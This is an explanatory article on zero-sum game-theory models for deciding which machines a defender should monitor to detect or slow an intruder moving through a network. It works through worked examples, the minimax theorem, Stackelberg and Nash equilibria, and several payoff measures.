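# Choosing which machines to monitor to slow a network attacker: zero-sum game models

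## Background: intruders inside a network, scarce monitoring and zero-sum games

Zero-sum game models of network monitoring are a mathematical way to decide which machines in a computer network to watch when an intruder is already inside and the defender cannot watch them all closely. The defender picks machines to monitor, and the attacker picks a route through the network to something valuable. The game is zero-sum because whatever helps one side hurts the other by the same amount. Solving it gives the defender a rule for choosing machines, usually partly at random, and a measure of how well the best attack can still do against that rule.

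### After the break-in

The first machine an intruder controls is rarely the intruder's target. It may be an office laptop whose owner opened a malicious attachment, or a web server exposed to the internet. Moving from there to other machines is called lateral movement. MITRE ATT&CK's *Lateral Movement*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, describes intruders who explore a network to find their target and then pivot through several systems and accounts to reach it. They may install their own remote-access tools, or log in with legitimate credentials and use the operating system's built-in tools, which can be harder to notice.

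*Game Strategies in Network Security* (Lye and Wing, 2002) works through an attack on a small network with a public web server, a private file server and a private workstation. An outsider can reach only the web server directly. The attacker breaks into it through its file-transfer program and plants a sniffer, a program that records passwords as they cross the network. The sniffer collects the passwords that people at the workstation use to log on to the servers. The attacker later retrieves them, cracks the workstation's main password and searches its disk for financial data. Lye and Wing relied on intuition to set the chance of getting control through the file-transfer program at 0.5 and the chance of cracking the workstation at 0.9.

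All this takes time, which gives the defender a chance to act. Dwell time is the number of days an intruder spends inside a network before anyone detects the intrusion. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response firm, put the median at 14 days for the firm's 2025 investigations, up from 11. That figure leaves out intrusions that nobody ever found. Criminal groups went for immediate impact, while espionage groups settled in for the long term, partly by using edge devices (equipment at the network's boundary) that nobody was monitoring.

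### Why defenders cannot watch everything

A defender can collect some kind of log from nearly every machine, and many organisations do. But they can't watch every machine closely, partly because equipment is limited. Kodialam and Lakshman (2003), in *Detecting Network Intrusion via Sampling*, considered an operator who looks for hostile packets (packets are the small units in which data travels) by sampling the traffic on selected links. Sampling in real time burdens the network and needs special hardware, so the operator has to stay within a total sampling budget.

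False alarms also take up analysts' time. Suppose the sensors in a network examine a million events a day, of which ten are hostile, and wrongly flag one harmless event in a thousand. Even if they catch all ten hostile events, analysts face about 1,010 alarms a day, 99% of them false. At ten minutes an alarm, checking them all would take 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Ten minutes is a reasonable guess, since the network manager whom Lye and Wing consulted allowed 10 to 15 minutes just to find out why one service had crashed and restart it. Less sensitive sensors would produce fewer alarms but miss more intrusions. The defender therefore has to decide which machines should get sensitive sensors and analysts' attention.

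### Attack graphs and placements

That decision requires a map of how an intruder could move, such as an attack graph. The graph's nodes are machines or footholds, and its arrows are the steps an intruder can take from one to the next. One machine can appear as several nodes, for instance one for control of an ordinary user account and another for full administrator rights. The target is the machine or asset the attacker wants to reach, and a route is a chain of arrows that ends there.

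According to *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026), security staff build these graphs from threat modelling and refine them through vulnerability scans and penetration tests, in which experts attack the network with permission. The resulting graph contains only the steps that somebody thought of or found. Kouam and Rass also require the graph to be acyclic, meaning that no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point, because they reason that an attacker whose exploits work has no cause to go round in circles. This requirement also ensures that a finite graph has a finite number of routes.

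A monitor, in these models, is any limited means of watching a machine. It can be an intrusion sensor, a manual inspection or a decoy. The monitoring budget, written *h*, is the number of machines the defender can monitor at once, and a placement is the set of machines monitored at one time. With *n* machines to choose from, the number of possible placements is

$$\binom{n}{h} = \frac{n!}{h!\,(n-h)!}$$

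which grows quickly. One of the networks that Kouam and Rass studied, a deliberately vulnerable demonstration system called Unguard, has 33 nodes, five of them targets. If the defender could monitor any of the other 28, five monitors would allow 98,280 placements. In practice the choice may be narrower, since a defender does not always have access to every node, and Kouam and Rass let the list of candidates shrink accordingly.

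### An example network with six nodes

Kouam and Rass illustrate their argument on a much smaller network. The intruder starts at node A and wants to reach the target T. There are three routes:

- A → B → T
- A → C → T
- A → D → E → T

If nobody is watching, the intruder succeeds with probability 0.80 on either short route and 0.35 on the long one. These probabilities are inputs to the example, and they are below 1 because the intruder may not finish before the defender's next round of work.

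The defender has a budget of *h* = 1 and can monitor one of B, C, D or E. An intruder who enters a monitored node is caught and the attack stops. Perfect detection is a strong assumption, which Kouam and Rass list among the limitations of their model, but it keeps the example simple. The table gives the attacker's chance of reaching T for each combination of placement and route.

| Monitored node | Route through B | Route through C | Route through D and E |
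|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.80 | 0 | 0.35 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| E | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

The rows for D and E are identical because a monitor on either node blocks the long route. Neither the defender nor the attacker has an option that is best against every choice the other could make, so each would benefit from knowing the other's choice in advance.

### Zero-sum games

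The table is a game in the mathematical sense because it has two players, a list of options for each, and a payoff for every combination. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Here the attacker's payoff is the probability of reaching T, and the defender's is the same number with a minus sign. Other payoffs are possible, such as the time an attack takes.

Real conflicts are rarely exactly zero-sum. Lye and Wing measured the attacker's reward mostly by the minutes of repair work an attack causes, but they found steps where the administrator's loss and the attacker's reward differed in size, so they did not use a zero-sum game. A zero-sum model is still useful because it gives the defender a guarantee without requiring a correct account of the attacker's motives. For example, an attacker who fears exposure more than failure may choose a different route from the one the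 game predicts. But if the defender has limited the chance of success on every route in the graph, that attacker's chance cannot exceed the limit either. The drawback is some unnecessary caution, since a defender who knew the attacker's real preferences might do better than the guarantee.

A pure strategy is a single choice, such as "monitor C" for the defender or "go through B" for the attacker. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. The defender's mixed strategy is a distribution over complete placements, because randomizing independently for each machine would sometimes select more machines than the budget allows and sometimes none.

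Suppose the defender of the example network places a single monitor on one of the four nodes at random, with probability 1/4 each. A short route is then unwatched three times in four and succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60. The long route is unwatched only when the monitor is on B or C, so it succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175. Kouam and Rass get about 0.20 for the long route because they model an attacker who treats the risks at D and E as independent and calculates 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.35. With a single monitor, the risks are not independent, since a monitor on D cannot also be on E.

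A best response is the choice that does best against a given strategy of the other player. The attacker's best response to the even four-way draw is either short route, with a 0.60 chance of success. The defender's best response to an attacker who always goes through C is to monitor C.

Kouam and Rass allow the defender only pure strategies, arguing that organisations need clear instructions and find randomised ones hard to carry out. This is a fair practical point, but the defender can lose a good deal by not randomising, as an even simpler network shows.

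### Why randomising helps

For example, an attacker might have two equally good routes, each certain to succeed if unwatched, while the defender has one perfect monitor. If the defender always watches the same route, an attacker who knows this choice can take the other route and succeed with probability 1.

If the defender tosses a fair coin to decide where the monitor goes, the attacker meets it half the time on either route, and the chance of success falls to 1/2. Knowing about the coin does not help the attacker. A biased coin would be worse for the defender. If the monitor sits on the first route with probability *p*, the attacker succeeds with probability 1 − *p* there and *p* on the other route, and can pick the route with the higher probability. That higher probability is smallest when *p* = 1/2.

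The attacker can also toss a coin to choose a route, and then succeeds half the time wherever the monitor is. So the defender can guarantee that the attacker's chance of success is at most 1/2, and the attacker can guarantee that it is at least 1/2. This makes 1/2 the value of the game, the best result each player can guarantee.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies has such a value. Write *x* for the defender's mixed strategy, *y* for the attacker's, and *u*(*x*, *y*) for the attacker's expected payoff. The minimax theorem states that

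$$\min_x \max_y u(x,y) \;=\; \max_y \min_x u(x,y) \;=\; v$$

On the left, the defender chooses a distribution first and the attacker responds to it. In the middle expression, the attacker chooses first. Moving second never hurts, because the second player has seen the first player's choice, so the left side is always at least as large as the middle one. With pure strategies only, the gap can be as wide as possible, as in the two-route network, where the left side is 1 and the middle is 0. The theorem states that the two are equal when mixed strategies are allowed. A defender's strategy that achieves the minimum on the left is a minimax strategy, and it guarantees *v* even if the attacker knows every probability in it. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (Xu, 2016) notes that the other standard solution concepts, Nash and Stackelberg equilibrium, lead to the same payoffs in zero-sum games.

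The defender only has to compare individual routes to check a guarantee. If the attacker mixes routes, the expected payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs on those routes, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The theorem applies to the monitoring games described here because an acyclic attack graph has finitely many routes and a fixed budget allows finitely many placements.

Randomising the monitor's position relies on the attacker not knowing where it has been placed, though they may know the odds of each placement. In the two-route network, an intruder who can find out where the monitor is before choosing a route gets past it every time, whatever odds the defender used. Kouam and Rass treat this as a worst case, which might follow from a leak or an insider's help.

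### Origins

Military research on interdiction, or blocking movement through a network, supplied much of the groundwork. In 1955 T. E. Harris and F. S. Ross wrote a secret report for the US Air Force on the railways of the western Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. The Pentagon declassified it in 1999 at the request of Schrijver, who describes it in *On the history of the transportation and maximum flow problems*. Harris and Ross reduced the railways to 44 nodes and 105 links and looked for the minimum cut, the set of links with the least total capacity whose loss would stop all traffic. McMasters and Mustin (1970), in *Optimal interdiction of a supply network*, studied which targets to hit, and how hard, on a limited budget. In most of this work the interdictor moves first and the other side sees the damage before choosing a route, as Washburn (2006) explains in a short review, *Continuous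 Network Interdiction*. Washburn and Wood (1995), in *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction*, instead studied a game with a hidden inspection, with drug smuggling in Latin America and the Caribbean in mind. An evader picks a path, an interdictor sets up an inspection point on one link, and both randomise. The number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the network, but they showed that methods for computing network flows find the optimal strategies in polynomial time. In 2002 Lye and Wing modelled an attacker against the administrator of a computer network. A year later Kodialam and Lakshman studied a game close to the smuggling one, in which an intruder chooses paths for a hostile packet and a network operator chooses which links to sample.

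## How slowing the attacker becomes a payoff

The example network's table gives probabilities of reaching T, but a defender might care more about how many hours an attack takes. The choice of payoff can change which machines the defender should monitor. Four payoffs are common: the chance of evading detection, the chance of reaching the target before the defender next acts, the expected time to the target, and discounted time, which gives more weight to early arrivals.

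### The chance of evading detection

Suppose the monitor at step *i* of a route catches a passing intruder with probability $p_i$. If the monitors work independently, the probability of getting through route *r* undetected is

$$q(r) = \prod_{i \in r} (1 - p_i)$$

An unmonitored step has $p_i = 0$, so it leaves the product unchanged. Two monitors that each catch 60% of intruders let 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% through.

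The packet-sampling game in Kodialam and Lakshman's *Detecting Network Intrusion via Sampling* uses the probability of detection as its payoff. If the network forwards packets only along shortest paths, the intruder can choose only where the packet enters. *Game-theoretic Resource Allocation for Malicious Packet Detection in Computer Networks*, by Vaněk, Yin and colleagues (2012), describes the earlier game as zero-sum with one source and one target. Its own version has several of each and uses the product formula, with $p_i$ as the fraction of traffic that the defender inspects at node *i*.

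A minimum-cut argument gives the value of a sampling game with one source and one target. Let $f_e$ be the traffic on link *e*, *M* the sum of $f_e$ over the links in the minimum cut, and *B* ≤ *M* the number of packets per second the operator can examine. The operator can sample a fraction *B*/*M* of the traffic on every link in the cut, which uses the whole budget. Every path from source to target crosses the cut, so the operator catches the attacker's packet with probability at least *B*/*M*.

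The intruder can hold the operator to that figure. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, a flow of size *M* can run from source to target without exceeding $f_e$ on any link. An intruder who picks a path at random in proportion to this flow crosses link *e* with probability at most $f_e/M$. The chance of detection is then at most

$$\sum_e p_e \frac{f_e}{M} \le \frac{B}{M}$$

because $\sum_e p_e f_e$ is the operator's total sampling. So *B*/*M* is the value.

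The same argument works for nodes. Suppose B, C, D and E in the example network each carry 1,000 packets a second, and the operator can examine 1,000 a second across all nodes but cannot sample at A or T. The minimum cut is B, C and either D or E, so *M* is 3,000 and the operator catches one packet in three. Splitting the long route's share between D and E would be slightly worse because the operator would inspect some packets twice, letting (5/6)² = 69.4% through instead of 66.7%. If C carried 3,000 packets a second, *M* would rise to 5,000 and the chance of detection would fall to one in five. The intruder would then use C three times in five, since sampling a busy machine takes more of the budget.

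Independence is reasonable here because each sensor draws its own random sample. It fails when the defender moves a single monitor around at random, as in the even four-way draw. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, therefore assume independence only once the placement is fixed. In that case logarithms turn the product into a sum:

$$-\ln q(r) = \sum_{i \in r} -\ln(1 - p_i)$$

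The attacker's safest route is then the shortest path in a network where step *i* has length $-\ln(1-p_i)$. If the attacker knows only the probability of each placement, the chance of evasion is an average of products, and in general no single set of step lengths gives it exactly.

The evasion payoff does not include time, so an intruder who takes a month to reach the target scores the same as one who takes an hour.

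### Arriving before the defender's next action

One way to bring time in is to give the attacker a deadline. If $T_r$ is the time an attack takes on route *r* and $\tau$ is the time until the defender next acts, the payoff is

$$P(T_r < \tau)$$

Kouam and Rass's figures of 0.80 and 0.35 for unwatched routes are probabilities of this kind. The payoff assumes that the defender's action ends the attack, for example by resetting passwords and reinstalling machines. It also requires a model of how many steps an attacker completes between inspections.

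The best placement can depend heavily on the deadline. Suppose a monitor in the example network now adds 3 hours to the attack instead of catching the intruder, perhaps because the intruder has to work around a decoy. Without a monitor, the short routes take 2 hours each and the long route takes 4.

If the defender acts at hour 3, the long route is always too slow, so the defender only needs to monitor the short ones, B and C. Choosing between them with equal probability makes half of all attacks late. If the defender acts at hour 4.5, all three routes are fast enough when unmonitored and too slow when monitored. The defender should then monitor each route with probability 1/3, and two-thirds of attacks succeed. If the defender acts at hour 8, every attack arrives in time, even on a monitored route.

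### Expected time to the target

A defender without a known deadline can try to make the average attack as long as possible. Let $t_i$ be the normal duration of step *i*, $d_i$ the delay a monitor adds there, and $m_i$ the probability that the defender monitors it. The attacker picks the route with the lowest expected time, so the defender solves

$$\max_m \min_r \sum_{i \in r} (t_i + m_i d_i)$$

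subject to the monitoring budget.

This is a randomised form of shortest-path interdiction. Israeli and Wood (2002), in *Shortest‐Path Network Interdiction*, studied an interdictor who destroys or lengthens links, within a limited budget, to make the shortest remaining path as long as possible. In that model, as *Interdiction of a Markovian Evader* (2010) explains, the evader uses only lowest-cost paths and knows about every cost increase. Length can represent quantities other than distance or time, including detection probabilities and the evader's effort, as Ketkov and Prokopyev (2018) note in *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information*.

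With a 3-hour monitor, the example network has these attack times in hours:

| Monitored node | Route through B | Route through C | Route through D and E |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| D or E | 2 | 2 | 7 |

Every row contains a 2, so a fixed placement gains the defender nothing if the attacker knows where the monitor is, however much delay the monitor adds.

If the defender monitors B half the time and C half the time, each short route takes either 2 or 5 hours with equal probability, for an average of 3.5. The long route takes 4, so the attacker prefers a short one and the defender guarantees an expected 3.5 hours. No other mix does better, because an attacker who tosses a coin between the short routes never needs more than 3.5 hours on average.

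If the monitor instead adds 6 hours, the same mix raises the average on the short routes to 5 hours, but the attacker can take the unmonitored long route in 4. The defender could ignore the long route while it was slower than the short ones. Now it is the fastest way in, so the defender has to shift some monitoring from B and C to cover it. This happens whenever the monitor adds more than 4 hours, because half of that delay then exceeds the 2-hour difference between the routes.

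The best mix makes all three routes equally slow. If the defender monitors B and C with probability *p* each, and either D or E with probability *q*, then

$$2 + 6p = 4 + 6q, \qquad 2p + q = 1$$

This gives *p* = 4/9 and *q* = 1/9, and every route takes 14/3 hours (about 4.67) on average. The attacker can keep the average from going any higher by taking each route a third of the time. The average unmonitored time is then 8/3 hours, and the attacker meets the monitor one time in three, which adds 2 hours on average.

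Expected time is easier to handle than evasion because delays add up. The expected delay from monitors on D and E is the sum of the two expected delays, whether or not the monitors' positions are independent. In *The Shortest Path Interdiction Problem with Randomized Interdiction Strategies*, Holzmann and Smith (2021) showed that linear programming solves the problem for a follower who knows only the odds of each interdiction, if every extra interdiction of a link adds the same amount to its length. If the added amounts grow or shrink with each interdiction, the problem becomes strongly NP-hard, so an efficient method for every network is unlikely to exist. In an example from Holzmann's *Network Interdiction under Uncertainty* (2019), an interdictor can make two interdictions against three routes. The best fixed choice leaves the follower with a route of length 4.8, and a randomised choice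 raises the expected length to about 5.43.

Zheng and Albert (2019), in *Interdiction models for delaying adversarial attacks against critical information technology infrastructure*, also measure the defender's success by delay. They model an attack as a project whose tasks are exploits, where each task can start only after all the tasks leading up to it are finished. The attackers do not choose among alternative routes, and the attack takes as long as its longest chain of tasks, which project managers call the critical path. The defender has a budget for security measures that make particular exploits take longer.

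This can reverse the advice. If the intruder in the example network needed something from all three routes and could work on them in parallel, the attack would take 4 hours, the time of the slowest route. A 3-hour monitor on B would lengthen it only to 5 hours, while one on D would lengthen it to 7. The defender should then always monitor the long route and has no reason to randomise. The defender therefore needs to know whether the arrows in an attack graph represent alternatives or requirements.

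In Zheng and Albert's model, the defender faces several attackers at once and maximises a weighted total of their completion times. Since the attackers do not interfere with each other, they are equivalent to one opponent who minimises the same total, so the game is still zero-sum. For measures whose effect is uncertain, Zheng and Albert use random delays and maximise the average total.

### Discounted time

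Averages break down when an attack can fail for good. If even 1% of attacks on a route end in a permanent lockout, the expected time on that route is infinite, although the other 99% may succeed within minutes. Discounted time avoids this problem. The attacker's payoff is

$$E\left[e^{-rT}\right]$$

where *T* is the time of arrival and *r* > 0 is the discount rate. Instant success is worth 1, later success is worth less, and failure counts as an infinite delay and is worth 0.

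Tan, Chin and Ling (2026), in *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers*, use this payoff for attackers who may need several attempts at each control, such as a firewall or a login. *T* includes the time spent on failed attempts. The defender divides a fixed amount of delay among the controls, because slowing every login would also slow legitimate users. In the simplest case of one of their examples, the attacker can take a slow route that always works and lasts 2.5 units of time, or a risky route with a preliminary step of 1 unit and then a single attempt of 0.1 units that succeeds one time in ten. With *r* = 1, the slow route is worth $e^{-2.5}$ ≈ 0.082 and the risky route 0.1 × $e^{-1.1}$ ≈ 0.033. An attacker who minimized expected time would reject the risky route whatever its odds, since any chance of permanent failure makes the average infinite.

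The discount rate can represent the attacker's impatience or the rate at which the defender acts. Suppose the defender's next action comes at random, at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. The probability that it has not come by time *T* is $e^{-rT}$, so discounted time is the deadline payoff with a random deadline. Tan and colleagues mention a similar interpretation, in which the length of an attempt represents the rate at which the defender would detect it. A constant rate is questionable if defenders work office hours or if an intruder becomes harder to spot after settling in. Finding the attacker's best play under this payoff is also harder when the attacker can switch routes along the way.

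### Why variable delay helps an impatient attacker

Expected time and discounted time can disagree about which placement is better. The reason is Jensen's inequality, which states that for a convex function the average of the function is at least the function of the average. Since $e^{-rT}$ is convex in *T*,

$$E\left[e^{-rT}\right] \ge e^{-rE[T]}$$

and the inequality is strict whenever *T* varies. Of two attacks with the same average duration, one with a fixed duration is therefore never worth more to the attacker than one with a variable duration.

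Take the 6-hour monitor and a coin toss between B and C. A short route then lasts either 2 hours or 8, with an average of 5. At a discount rate of 0.5 per hour, the attacker's payoff is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-4} \approx 0.193$$

A route that always took 5 hours would be worth only $e^{-2.5}$ ≈ 0.082 to the attacker. A quick success adds a lot to the attacker's payoff, but a very long delay reduces the payoff only slightly more than a fairly long one does, because the payoff cannot fall below zero.

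This reverses the ranking of the two mixes from the hours example:

| Chance of monitoring B, C and the long route | Lowest expected time on any route | Highest discounted payoff on any route (*r* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 4.00 hours | 0.193 |
| 4/9, 4/9, 1/9 | 4.67 hours | 0.213 |

A defender who wants a long average attack should choose the second row, and one who faces a discounting attacker should choose the first. Without a monitor, the long route takes 4 hours and is worth $e^{-2}$ ≈ 0.135 to the discounting attacker, less than the gamble on a short route, so covering it wastes monitoring that would be better used on B and C. For discount rates above about 0.24 per hour, the long route needs no monitor. When the rate is very low, $e^{-rT}$ is close to 1 − *rT*, and the best choice is nearly the same under both payoffs.

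Discounted time seems the better choice for a defender with other chances to catch the intruder, such as a security team that may notice something at any hour. Under expected time, stretching an attack from 20 hours to 26 counts as much as stretching it from 2 to 8, though by hour 20 the team may well have ended it. A defender facing a discounting attacker also has reason to prefer modest delays on every route to large delays on randomly chosen ones. Adding 3 hours to both short routes every time would be much better than adding 6 hours to one of them at random, although the average delay is the same. Whether the budget allows this depends on the equipment.

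### When the zero-sum assumption is fair

The zero-sum assumption is easiest to justify when the attacker is unknown and the payoff measures the defender's loss. The mix of 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9 guarantees an average of 4.67 hours even against an attacker who discounts time. If the defender instead bases the payoff on a guess at the attacker's gain, the guarantee applies to that gain, which may have little to do with the damage.

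Monitoring has costs that no attacker receives, so it might seem to rule out a zero-sum game. The usual solution is to turn these costs into limits on the defender's choices. Kodialam and Lakshman do this with the sampling budget, and Vaněk and colleagues with the average delay that inspections cause to ordinary traffic. Lin and colleagues limit false alarms in the same way. If sensor *i* raises a false alarm with probability $a_i$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm is

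$$1 - \prod_i (1 - a_i)$$

Ten sensors with a 1% rate each have a combined rate of 9.6%, and the defender may use only placements whose combined rate stays below a chosen ceiling. Lin and colleagues use this limit in a game that is not zero-sum, since the two players have separate payoffs for each target, but it works equally well in a zero-sum game.

Limits work less well when the defender wants to weigh costs against security. *Optimizing Investments in Cyber Hygiene for Protecting Healthcare Users* (Panda, Panaousis and colleagues, 2020) adds an indirect cost, such as the time hospital staff spend on training, to the defender's expected damage, but the attacker gains nothing from that time.

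Even so, a cost that depends only on the placement does little harm to the zero-sum model. Suppose monitoring the long route causes disruption that the defender considers as bad as losing one hour of delay. The disruption is the same whichever route the attacker takes, so subtracting an hour from every entry in that placement's row of the table does not affect the attacker's choice among routes. In the 6-hour example, the defender's best mix stays the same and the net guarantee falls from 4.67 hours to 4.56. Costs that depend on both players' choices are a bigger problem because they can change the attacker's choice.

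The model of Vaněk and colleagues includes a penalty for getting caught. The defender may block a machine after detecting a hostile packet from it, and the attacker then loses the use of that machine. Any penalty above zero makes the game no longer zero-sum. In their small example, with two sources and with targets worth 2 and 6, the attacker uses both sources when the penalty is below 0.8 and only one when it is between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2, the attacker doesn't attack and the defender loses nothing. At a penalty of 1, the defender's expected loss is 0.858, while the attacker's expected gain is 0.001. The best division of inspections between nodes also changes with the penalty.

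A zero-sum model of the same network sets the penalty to zero, so it leaves out the possibility of deterring an attack altogether. Vaněk and colleagues used one anyway as an approximation because it was much easier to solve. With five sources and five targets, their general method solves more than 7,500 optimisation problems, one for each attacker strategy, while the zero-sum version solves only one.

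A defender who models the attacker's own priorities risks relying on a deterrent that does not affect the attacker. Vaněk and colleagues set the penalty to zero for attackers who forge the source addresses on their packets, because the defender then cannot tell which machine to block.

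## What counts as an optimal choice of machines

For a given payoff, the best choice of machines depends on what the attacker knows when picking a route. Some attackers can find out exactly where the monitors are. Others know how often the defender watches each machine but not where the monitors are today, and some know neither. Game theorists use a different solution concept for each situation. In a zero-sum game, knowing these frequencies doesn't help the attacker, but knowing the actual placement can help a great deal.

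### Three solution concepts

Let *u*(*s*, *r*) be the attacker's payoff when the defender uses placement *s* and the attacker takes route *r*. In a pure Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender commits to one placement, and the attacker sees it and takes the best route against it. The defender therefore solves

$$\min_s \max_r u(s,r)$$

In a mixed Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender commits to a mixed strategy *x*. The attacker knows *x* but has to choose a route without seeing which placement the defender has drawn, so the defender solves

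$$\min_x \max_r u(x,r)$$

In a mixed Nash equilibrium, neither player sees the other's choice. It is a pair of mixed strategies, *x*\* for the defender and *y*\* for the attacker, from which neither player gains by deviating alone:

$$u(x^*,y) \le u(x^*,y^*) \le u(x,y^*) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y$$

Xu considers the Stackelberg model appropriate when attackers watch the defences before they strike. They can learn from past patrols how often the defender covers each target, but they have to plan the attack before the defender randomly chooses which targets to cover that day. A Nash equilibrium fits better when attackers do little surveillance or cannot see the defences, as with plainclothes police. Xu includes malware in this group, since it typically doesn't analyse the defender's past behaviour.

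The defender may not know which model fits. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues studied this problem in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014), for defenders who protect separate targets such as flights or airport terminals. They point out that the two models also assume different things about the attacker's knowledge. An attacker who has observed the defender's probabilities can work out a best response without knowing the defender's payoffs, but one who hasn't observed them needs those payoffs to predict the defender's strategy.

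### Fixed placements in the example network

In the example network, an attacker who sees the monitor on B goes through C, and one who sees it on C goes through B. If it is on D or E, both short routes are open. The attacker's chance of reaching T is 0.80 in every case, so the pure Stackelberg value is 0.80 and all four placements are equally good. None of them helps the defender, because the attacker's chance would also be 0.80 with no monitor.

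Even if the defender hides the placement, no combination of one placement and one route is a Nash equilibrium, because one side would always rather switch. If the defender watches B and the attacker goes through C, the defender would rather watch C. The attacker would then rather go through B, and so on. If the monitor is on the long route, the attacker takes a short one, and the defender wants to move the monitor there.

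Lin and colleagues prove that a pure Nash equilibrium need not exist using a network with just two separate routes, each leading to its own target. The defender has one perfect sensor. The attacker can attack either target, both or neither, and the payoffs are not zero-sum. An undetected attack on a target gives the attacker 3 and the defender −1, and a detected one gives the attacker −1 and the defender 1. The table lists the defender's payoff first:

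| Sensor | Attack on route 1 | Attack on route 2 | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1, 3 | −1, 3 | −2, 6 |
| Route 1 | 1, −1 | −1, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Route 2 | −1, 3 | 1, −1 | 0, 2 |

Staying away gives both players 0, and the attacker can always do better than that. The proof checks each choice the defender could make:

- With no sensor, the attacker's best response is to attack both targets for a payoff of 6. The defender would then gain by placing the sensor on either route, which raises the defender's payoff from −2 to 0.
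- With the sensor on route 1, the attacker's best response is to use only route 2, for a payoff of 3. The defender would then gain by moving the sensor to route 2, which raises the defender's payoff from −1 to 1.
- With the sensor on route 2, the same argument applies with the routes swapped.

In each case the defender wants to change the placement after the attacker has responded, so no pair of fixed choices is stable. John Nash proved that every finite game has a mixed equilibrium. In this game's equilibrium, the defender puts the sensor on each route with probability 1/2 and the attacker attacks both targets. Each attack is then worth 1 to the attacker on average, so dropping one would lower the attacker's payoff. The defender gets 0 with the sensor on either route and would get −2 without it. Only the defender needs to randomise, because this attacker can use both routes at once.

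### The best mix for the example network

The attacker in the example network takes one route at a time. Suppose the defender monitors B or C, each with probability 1/2. Each short route is then open half the time and succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40. The long route is always open but succeeds with probability 0.35. The attacker's chance of reaching T is therefore at most 0.40, half the chance against a fixed placement that the attacker could see.

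The attacker can guarantee a 0.40 chance of success by going through B or C with probability 1/2 each. A monitor on B or C stops this attacker half the time, which leaves a 0.40 chance. A monitor on D or E never stops the attacker, which leaves 0.80. So neither player can improve on 0.40 while the other keeps to its half-half mix, and the two mixes form a Nash equilibrium.

No other mix does as well for the defender as watching B and C with probability 1/2 each. With one monitor, these probabilities add up to at most 1, so any other mix watches at least one of the two less than half the time. The attacker can then take that route and succeed with a probability above 0.40. The even four-way draw, which gave the attacker a 0.60 chance of success, puts the monitor on the long route half the time, although that route needs no monitoring.

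The attacker has no reason to use the long route either. An attacker who took it one time in ten against the defender's best mix would lower the overall chance of success from 0.40 to 0.395. This would change if the long route succeeded often enough when unwatched. If that probability were 0.50, for example, the defender would have to watch B and C with probability 4/9 each and the long route with probability 1/9, and all three routes would then succeed with probability 4/9, or about 0.44.

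| Solution concept | What the attacker knows | Defender's best choice | Attacker's chance of reaching T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Stackelberg | The actual placement | Any one node | 0.80 |
| Mixed Stackelberg | The odds, but not the draw | B or C, probability 1/2 each | 0.40 |
| Mixed Nash | Neither | B or C, probability 1/2 each | 0.40 |

### Publishing the odds and revealing the draw

The last two rows of the table agree because the game is zero-sum. The defender's problem in the mixed Stackelberg game is the left side of the equation in the minimax theorem, so its result is the value of the game, *v*.

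Now take any Nash equilibrium (*x*\*, *y*\*) and let *w* be the attacker's payoff in it. The attacker cannot gain by deviating, so

$$w = \max_y u(x^*,y) \ge \min_x \max_y u(x,y) = v$$

The defender cannot gain by deviating either, so

$$w = \min_x u(x,y^*) \le \max_y \min_x u(x,y) = v$$

Together these give *w* = *v*. The first line also shows that *x*\* is an optimal commitment, since the attacker's best payoff against it is *v*.

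A defender can therefore publish the probabilities without improving the attacker's chance of success. In the example network, an intruder who knows that the monitor is on B or C with probability 1/2 each still succeeds with probability at most 0.40. McCann and Dahan (2023) rely on this equality in *Network Inspection Using Heterogeneous Sensors for Detecting Strategic Attacks*. They solve a zero-sum game in which both players move at the same time and apply the solution to attackers who observe the inspection strategy before acting.

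Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, stresses that committing to a mixed strategy differs from randomly choosing a fixed strategy to commit to. If the attacker sees which placement was drawn, the defender's expected result only averages the results of committing to each fixed placement, so it can't be better than the best of them. In rock-paper-scissors, a player can safely announce that each move has probability 1/3, but will lose if they reveal the move they drew before the opponent chooses.

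Leaks can fall between these extremes. Suppose the intruder in the example network learns the current placement with probability *l* and otherwise knows only the odds. The chance of reaching T is then

$$0.80\,l + 0.40\,(1-l)$$

A leak one time in four raises it from 0.40 to 0.50. So a defender who chooses sensor settings at random should worry more about who can see the current settings than about who can see the policy used to choose them.

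### What changes when payoffs are not zero-sum

Lin and colleagues show that all of this still holds if the defender's loss is a fixed multiple of the attacker's gain. The two players can measure their payoffs in different units, such as hours and dollars, as long as the conversion rate is the same for every outcome. If the rate varies, the solution concepts can give different answers.

One consequence is that the defender can gain by committing first. Conitzer illustrates this with a small abstract game, in which the leader's payoff comes first:

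| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays U | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays D | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

U earns the leader 1 more than D whatever the follower does. If the players move at the same time, the follower expects U and plays L, and the leader gets 1. A leader who can commit to D gets 2, because the follower then prefers R. The leader does even better by committing to play D with probability 0.51 and U with probability 0.49. The follower still prefers R, and the leader averages 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. Moving the probabilities closer to even brings the average as close to 2.5 as the leader likes. A promise the leader could break would not work, because the leader would always want to switch to U afterwards and the follower would expect it.

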